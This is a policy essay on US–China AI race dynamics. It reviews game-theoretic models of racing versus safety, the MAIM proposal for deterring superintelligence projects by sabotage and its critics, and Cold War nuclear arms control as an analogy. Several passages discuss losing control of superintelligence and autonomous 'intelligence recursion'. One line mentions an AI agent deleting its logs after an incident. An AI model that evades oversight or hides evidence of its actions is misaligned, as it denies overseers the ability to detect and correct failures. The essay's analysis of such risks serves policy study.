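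In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because safety precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

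Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both capabilities.

With full information, the leader knows how close its rival is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is the lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. The second team could still overtake by taking even less care, but it would rather lose because its AI would then be so likely to cause a disaster.

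More information sometimes lowers the risk. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both teams know everything. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when the teams know nothing, but that is hardly an option for the United States and China, which can test many of each other's models.

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With two fully informed teams and μ = 2, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims. They also favour fewer teams. With e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk under complete ignorance from zero to 60%. American AI companies compete with one another as well as with China, so a two-team model may understate the risk.

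The safety formula is also a precise version of the political argument for staying ahead, because a longer lead permits more care. But the leader in the model gains nothing extra from winning by a wide margin, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A government that valued a wide margin would keep some of its lead instead of using it all for safety.

### When a lead makes a race safer

Later models are more favorable to openness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that race for a powerful military technology and trade safety against performance. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. On balance, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except where a small lead in performance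 makes victory much more likely.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins, which makes the race as decisive as possible. This assumption probably explains much of the disagreement. If wars still depend heavily on factories and logistics, as Bauschard argues, a small lead in AI matters little and openness should help. But a small lead could be decisive if AI systems that build better AI systems let the leader pull away quickly.

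Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI differ enough that a government could easily make this mistake.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that whether a race becomes safer when the laggard catches up depends on how hostile and how capable the laggard is. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time and keep deciding whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is not far behind cuts corners because this is its only chance of winning, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

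China in 2026 could fit either description. It has far less computing power than the United States but trails by only months on many tests, and its government deeply distrusts Washington. In the model, export controls would reduce the danger if they pushed China so far back that it gave up on the frontier, but increase it if they left China a little further behind and much angrier. Brundage and Werner (2025) make a related point without a formal model in *America First Meets Safety First*, warning that Beijing may cut corners on safety if American AI appears to threaten Communist Party rule.

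In the model of Stafford and colleagues, safety research can also fail to reduce risk, or even increase it, because once a technology becomes somewhat safer, states may deploy a more powerful version that they would otherwise have avoided. The effect fades once the technology is safe enough. Until then, sharing safety methods while competing on everything else may lead the two countries to deploy riskier systems.

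Trading discoveries for restraint might work better than giving them away. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. Each side keeps the pact because it would lose by breaking it, but when the prize for winning is large, this holds only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. The American policy of keeping chips and model outputs away from China is almost the opposite of such a trade.

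### Whether a worse disaster stops the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. It finds that the size of a possible catastrophe does not affect whether competitors act now or wait. In the model, the catastrophe does the same harm to every competitor, whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a competitor compares the two options. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion from a prisoner's dilemma in which states care more about relative power than about safety. A state that pauses for safety loses ground at once, while the danger from badly controlled AI comes later.

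The same cancellation kept mutual racing stable in the worked example, but there it happened only when the other country was certain to race. If the other country restrains, a government that also restrains avoids the disaster altogether, so the size of the disaster matters a great deal. The main question is whether a joint pause would remove the danger, or whether someone else, such as a third country or a criminal gang with an open-weight model, could still cause the disaster.

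*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a joint pause removes this risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

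If losing control of AI would do enough harm, both states pause out of self-interest. If that harm is small compared with their fear of losing the race, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, they may face an assurance game, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. It is also possible that the leader pauses because it has the most to lose, while the laggard races to take advantage. A pause is more likely when the prize for winning is smaller or when there is some doubt that superintelligence is possible.

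The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Roussel and colleagues also argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They rely largely on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what either president believes. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. That affiliation is a reason to look closely at the numbers chosen for the paper, though it does not affect the algebra.

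*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single choice with a race that continues indefinitely. Two firms decide at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. If it goes further, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

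When the hazard is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. Suppose, for example, that the hazard beyond the threshold is constant, racing together makes profits grow by 4% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. Pacing together then lowers profit growth by two percentage points, so both firms are better off pacing once the chance of disaster exceeds roughly 2% a year. A government that counted lost lives as well as lost profits would want to slow down sooner.

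The follower goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the threshold and then waits until safety knowledge arrives or its rival catches up. This resembles Amodei's view that an American slowdown should last no longer than the American lead. The leader can reduce the danger by itself because, in this model, the danger depends only on the most advanced system. In the worked example, by contrast, one country's restraint achieved nothing if the other raced.

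Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product. The worked example shows why if the countries play it repeatedly, with d = 0 and a rule that one violation ends restraint forever. A country that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 for one round, then 2 in every later round. It does better by keeping the bargain if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If cheating stays hidden for one extra round, it must value each round at least about 58% as much. So openness can help two rivals keep a bargain, even if it would make a race without a bargain more dangerous.

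Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. One difference between companies and countries is that a company's rivals cannot lawfully attack its data centres.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that governments use the threat of sabotage to keep each other in check. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that seeks dominance through superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

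*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the reasoning in a reply to critics. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to disarm its nuclear rivals, and they could not safely trust its promises not to. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop the project early. They have the means to sabotage it because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, security at most AI companies is poor, and the chip supply chain is fragile. A state that expects such sabotage has less reason to start the project.

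The threatened measures escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to gain some years until the two sides can agree on better verification.

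Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at RAND, an American think tank that does much of its work for the government, doubted that the threat would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In the worked example, suppose d is 0 and the other country tries to stop a lone racer. If sabotage merely returns the racer to the 4 points it would have had under mutual restraint, racing is still worth trying, since it may bring 5 and cannot bring less than 4. If sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, it deters racing when it succeeds more than one time in five. MAIM can therefore deter a racer only if sabotage would leave it worse off than mutual restraint, and more damaging sabotage is more likely to start a war.

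Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous research methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. The argument about slowing the racer is convincing, but the point about revealing its intentions describes how a crisis would unfold more than how anyone would avoid one.

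The critics also disagree among themselves about how fast events would move. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. David Abecassis worries that a recursion could succeed within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one, but that most forecasts expect it to take months or years, which is long enough to intervene. Their position depends on a recursion being fast enough to be decisive but slow enough for spies to notice. This is possible, but nobody has evidence for it yet.

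It is also hard for outsiders to tell when a company has crossed a red line at fully autonomous AI research. AI systems already help to build their successors, so a company may approach the line gradually, with no clear moment of crossing. Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness is useful. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. But other countries may have left the grid alone for different reasons, such as having no motive to attack it outside a war.

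Several critics fear that poor intelligence would lead a government to strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, since frightened states would consider sabotage even without a doctrine for it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less reassuring than they seem to think, because China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

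*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points to a further weakness, which grows over time. If companies learn to protect their systems against hackers and saboteurs, rivals will be left with only missile strikes. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to avoid protections that rivals would see as a serious escalation. But weak security also lets criminals steal models, and few governments would reassure a rival by leaving their best laboratory exposed.

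MAIM would also make accidents harder to interpret. If both governments had announced that they might sabotage each other's computers, the American agent in the hospital case would have looked like the first step in a deliberate escalation.

Some RAND researchers propose making it less frightening to lose the race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the country better able to withstand a rival that reaches AGI first. In the worked example, this means a higher payoff for restraining alone. Raising that payoff from 0 to 1 lowers the trust that restraint requires at d = 0.2 from two thirds to one half. A country can take such steps without anyone's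 agreement, and they threaten nobody as long as they protect networks rather than prepare attacks.

### The Manhattan Trap

People who argue for racing to superintelligence usually assume that whoever has it first would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that they make the race self-defeating. The title refers to proposals for an American superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project.

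If superintelligence can cancel out a nuclear arsenal, China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. China might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have little need to race. It also might not attack if it did not know about the project, but a project that needs huge data centres is unlikely to stay secret. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is too close to leave time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would take time and resources away from safety research, so the race itself would raise the probability of disaster.

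If the United States avoided a war, it would have a hastily developed system able to overpower any army, and losing control of that system would be as bad as losing to China. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would hold more power than courts, Congress or voters could check, so the race might end the American democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game. In their payoff table, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. The other two payoffs appear to be swapped, because as printed they would make cooperation the best choice even against a country that races. With the swap corrected, a lone racer gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0, so cooperation is at least as good as racing if the probability that the other side cooperates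 is at least one in nine. In the worked example, that threshold was two thirds at d = 0.2. The thresholds differ only because the two examples use different numbers, which are illustrative in both cases.

If the threshold is that low, even imperfect monitoring would be enough. The argument is strongest against people who already believe in a decisive advantage. It is less relevant to a government that wants better AI for its economy and armed forces and regards superintelligence as distant. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because civilian and military uses are too hard to tell apart. They limit their proposal to superintelligence projects, which they expect to be easier to recognise.

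*The Manhattan Trap* and MAIM respond to the same fear and are more alike than their names suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM's deterrence to lead to inspections and enforceable agreements. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war may be enough to enforce an agreement. In practice, both plans require each government to believe that the other could detect a secret project, which depends partly on how much each is willing to reveal.

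### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single actor with fixed preferences. The American government cannot choose restraint as a single actor would when companies own the systems and can lobby against the rules. A president may also value the next election more than the next decade, which makes cheating more attractive in the repeated game. Chinese leaders do not face such elections, but they too depend on companies and local officials who may not report bad news.

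The models also need a probability of disaster, which nobody can measure. In the worked example, raising this probability, d, from 0.05 to 0.2 turns a race that no amount of trust could stop into one that a government would leave if it were fairly confident in its rival. Experts' estimates differ by more than that. A model can show what follows from each estimate, but not which estimate is right or which one officials in Washington and Beijing believe.

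Finally, most of the models concern a single finish line, such as superintelligence, and a civilisation-scale disaster. An accident like the one in the hospital case is far smaller. If a disaster means a loss of L points instead of 10, the threshold becomes p ≥ 2 / (1 + dL), and restraint can never be worthwhile unless the expected loss, dL, is at least as large as the 1 point gained by racing alone. Most governments would consider two deaths and a week of paper records a much smaller loss than that, so shared harm from ordinary accidents is unlikely to slow AI development by itself. The threshold does not apply to promises to report accidents, which require a government to give up much less.

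## What the nuclear record shows

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar choices from the 1940s, when they began competing over nuclear technology that could destroy them both. They tried many kinds of restraint, from proposing a world authority that would own every dangerous nuclear plant to linking their capitals by teletype. Proposals for restraint on AI often draw on this history.

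### The plan that failed in 1946

In March 1946, eight months after the first atomic test, a group of American experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a way for the United States to give up the bomb. They feared an arms race and then a war that would wipe out cities. Their plan is named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that its framers expected it to work, though it sounds naive now.

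The experts thought that inspectors alone could not keep countries from building bombs. They wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. Countries could keep civilian power stations, using fuel that the Authority had treated so that nobody could make a bomb from it. People at the time believed such a treatment existed, but it does not. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

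President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch told the UN that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His terms were much harsher than the experts'. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, and Moscow could not use its Security Council veto to prevent it. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, during which the United States would give up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were Washington's limited knowledge of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking Moscow to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

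Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs at the time. In December the American plan won ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

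Baruch's terms gave Moscow good reasons to refuse, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better terms would have changed the outcome. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. He did not seem to fear an arms race, and he opposed any foreign inspectors. American support for international control was also weak. Many officials wanted the bomb to defend Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years because they thought the Soviet Union lacked industry and good uranium.

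Inspection was the hardest problem. Checks thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet secrets, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that both governments would have accepted. They warn that this is only one case and that evidence from the Soviet side is thin. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That reluctance mattered, but so did the order of the steps, because each side asked the other to go first. A proposal to open China's data centres to inspection while American companies kept their best models to themselves would have the same flaw.

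### Messages during a crisis

Sixteen years later the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike, according to former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard scholar Graham Allison in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023).

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev sent a letter offering a way to end the crisis, and it took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. Before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second message with tougher demands, and his advisers could not tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or been overruled. That same day an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and Soviet officers in Cuba shot down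 another without asking Moscow. When Khrushchev finally accepted a settlement, he announced it on the radio because that was faster than a diplomatic cable.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. They used a teletype rather than a telephone because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. During the Six-Day War of 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to help it. Soviet forces could watch the aircraft themselves, so they could partly check his explanation. An explanation of an AI incident would be more believable if the victim could likewise check it against its own evidence.

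The Accidents Agreement of September 1971 added rules about what the United States and the Soviet Union had to tell each other, because both feared that a stray missile or a faulty warning could start a war. Each promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised launches, and to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war. They also had to report unidentified objects detected by their warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. A country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. The agreement has no inspections and depends on each government's wish not to have its accident mistaken for an attack. Much of the text would fit the hospital case if "AI agent" replaced "nuclear weapon".

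American and Soviet crews used to harass each other at sea by steering close, aiming guns and flying low over decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, the navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres and stop simulating attacks. The navies checked compliance themselves, since both crews would see a collision and could photograph it. Officers met every year to review complaints, mostly in private, and kept meeting when relations were at their worst in the 1980s.

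Naval officers reported that serious incidents became less common, though Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. The evidence for this agreement is better than for most nuclear agreements, because close encounters at sea happened often enough for people to notice a change. The agreement did not require either navy to give up any ships.

### How Chernobyl produced a duty to report

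The closest model for reporting AI incidents came out of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. A reactor at the power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell other countries. On Monday morning, alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away detected radioactive dust on a worker's shoes. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none. Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences that evening, after the radioactive cloud had already crossed several borders.

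Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The responsible government must immediately tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when and where the accident happened and what kind of accident it was, then send further details as they become available. Every member names an office that other countries can reach at any hour. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined.

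Two features of the convention would carry over well to AI. It covers accidents at private companies under a government's jurisdiction, so a government cannot excuse its silence by saying that a private company owns the plant. It also calls for a first notice before anyone knows the cause. In the hospital case, a similar rule would have required a call on Saturday instead of Wednesday, even though most of the details were still missing.

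The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and compliance has been uneven. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to a Russian reprocessing plant, but Russia denied any such release. An AI agent that deletes its logs leaves no comparable evidence for other countries to detect.

Circumstances also did much to speed up the agreement. The accident had embarrassed Moscow worldwide, every neighbour had measured the fallout, and the promise was easy to make because nobody had to shut down a reactor. A serious AI accident might create a similar opening, but only if both governments agreed that it was an accident.

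### Limits on weapons

The first real limit on the nuclear arms race, apart from a 1959 treaty that kept weapons out of Antarctica, was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, signed 18 years after the first bomb. Under it, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty came amid public fear of fallout. An American hydrogen bomb test had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth.

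The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union could each detect such tests from their own territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Underground tests were harder to verify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Moscow offered at most three, so the treaty still allowed underground tests. Fallout declined, but the two powers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

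The United States and the Soviet Union also worried about other countries getting the bomb. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power, and the five countries that had already tested a weapon promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. IAEA inspectors check that civilian material does not go into bombs, although Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until its defeat in 1991.

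Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty deserves some of the credit, but so do American promises to defend allies who might otherwise have built their own. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm has fared worse. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for that promise now have reason to doubt it. If the two AI powers asked everyone else to forgo the most dangerous systems, they would face the same doubt.

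The United States and the Soviet Union took 27 years to limit their own arsenals. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, held each country to two small missile-defence sites. The reasoning was that a country with a good shield might feel safe enough to strike first, and a rival that expected this might strike even earlier. Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with them. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the ABM Treaty. Moscow admitted the violation six years later.

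The SALT I freeze counted launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile. The world total had passed 10,000 warheads by 1959. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, 14 years after SALT I. By the start of 2026 it had fallen 83%, to about 12,187. AI negotiators could easily repeat the mistake of SALT I by limiting whatever is simplest to count, such as the size of a training run, while companies improve their models in other ways.

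Treaties explain only part of the fall in nuclear weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles, and the START I treaty of 1991 cut long-range ones. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. The two governments cut their weapons once they had less to fight about. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who are sceptical of arms control with Beijing, similarly argue that Washington today cannot decide on China's behalf whether there will be a decent peace. Treaties still helped in the 1980s and 1990s, because they got both sides to destroy missiles while relations were good, and neither side could bring those missiles back when relations soured.

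### China's path into the treaties

China was at first a fierce critic of this system. In 1963 it denounced the test ban as a fraud by countries that wanted to keep their nuclear monopoly, much as Chinese commentators now describe American calls to slow AI. China tested its first bomb 14 months later and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. It also rejected the NPT as a superpower arrangement.

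China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in 1992. In 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China had come to want foreign reactors and trade, and after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 it also wanted to end its diplomatic isolation. Joining the NPT required China to give up little, since the treaty recognises any country that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as a nuclear power.

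China's decision to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a government can come to accept rules it once called a trap. But China took 24 years to join, and did so only after it had nuclear weapons. That precedent weakens the hope that Beijing will accept limits on AI while it is still behind.

China has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal. SIPRI puts that arsenal at about 620 warheads and says it is growing faster than any other. If China had 1,000 warheads in 2030, its stockpile would still be only about a quarter the size of either the American or the Russian one. Beijing has long said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms in November 2023, but China declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

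### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, capped each country's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 until it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges, demanding that Washington end its support for Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the limit, but not by much. Satellite monitoring and habit apparently kept the limit roughly in place for a while without inspections.

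President Putin had offered to respect New START's limits for one more year. Trump declined, saying he wanted a better treaty that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Russia's foreign minister said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, PBS reported in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. An American official told an audience in Washington that he knew of no understanding that both countries would do so. The two arsenals may therefore still be close to the old limits, but neither government has promised the other to keep to them. By October the Kremlin was calling the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous.

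In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

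History gives little reason to read much into the 1985 Reagan-Gorbachev pledge that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." The pledge came two years before the INF Treaty, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to prepare the way for the treaty. But five nuclear powers, including Russia, endorsed it again in January 2022, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month. The 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control nuclear weapons is the same kind of declaration.

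China's position on nuclear cuts may have shifted at Shenzhen. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, writes that China still insists on it, and one omission is thin evidence of a new policy. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. They may find this easier to agree on than limits on their arsenals, as their Cold War predecessors did.

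### How much was luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Restraint may not fully explain this, because agreements had little to do with avoiding disaster in several near misses. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a single switch kept one of them from exploding. In 1979 a training tape made American warning screens show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, but he was largely guessing, and another officer might have reported an attack.

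Notification can fail too. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed it on to the radar crews.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from a long peace is. If the chance of nuclear war is p in every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is

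(1 − p)ⁿ

Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, a span of 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through those 77 years without one would be about 93%. At 1% a year it would be 46%, and at 3% about 10%. Someone who first thought 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only two to one, although the higher figure means ten times the yearly risk. The actual risk also varied a great deal from year to year and was far higher in 1962 than in 1992.

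Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the hotline or the treaties, so the record cannot show that they prevented a war. The case for them rests on narrower evidence, such as the slow messages in 1962 that a direct line would have sped up. The near misses are also a warning about AI incidents. Petrov had some minutes and an instinct that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, while an official facing an unfamiliar AI failure may have no such instinct.

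### Kissinger and Allison's analogy

In an October 2023 article, Kissinger and Allison argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had found common interests even as they raced to build nuclear weapons. Both wanted to keep the weapons from other countries and terrorists, and to avoid a war that would destroy them. Kissinger and Allison believed that the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, had little time to do the same. They proposed that the two presidents start with a private conversation and appoint a joint group of scientists to advise them, and that an international agency like the IAEA follow in time.

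In "The Path to AI Arms Control" (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison rejected both a pause in AI development and a global body with power over governments, because similar nuclear proposals had failed. They wrote that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. The ABM Treaty, which Kissinger helped negotiate, is at least a partial exception. It allowed research, but for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, Washington and Moscow went without the national missile defences that each had feared the other would build.

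Kissinger and Allison named three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead in AI, AI is digital and hard to observe, and it moves too fast for long negotiations. Kissinger had been more pessimistic in 2019, when he said that with AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). Missile negotiators could reveal how many missiles they had without making them useless, but a government that reveals how its hacking agent gets into a network lets the rival fix the weakness it exploits.

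### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Nuclear limits depended on counting. Missile silos are easy to count because they are large and stay in place, but an AI model fits on a few drives and can be copied to a hundred places within a day. The chips that train and run the models are physical, so they are what an agreement would most likely count. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) also see several traits that make AI hard to control, but they think modest steps now would give later agreements a better chance.

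Governments paid for and owned the early bombs, so a leader who signed a treaty could carry it out. Private ownership makes limits on AI harder to agree on and enforce, but it is less of an obstacle to reporting. The convention adopted after Chernobyl requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, including accidents at privately run facilities.

AI also has far more civilian value than nuclear technology had in 1946, when cheap atomic electricity was still a hope. A ban would cost both economies a great deal. Rivalry over civilian uses need not rule out agreements. Brundage and Werner recall that the two Cold War powers competed to sell reactors abroad while they signed arms treaties. But nuclear inspectors had a physical boundary between civilian and military uses, because most power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less and bombs usually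 need around 90%. Nobody has found a similar boundary inside a general AI model.

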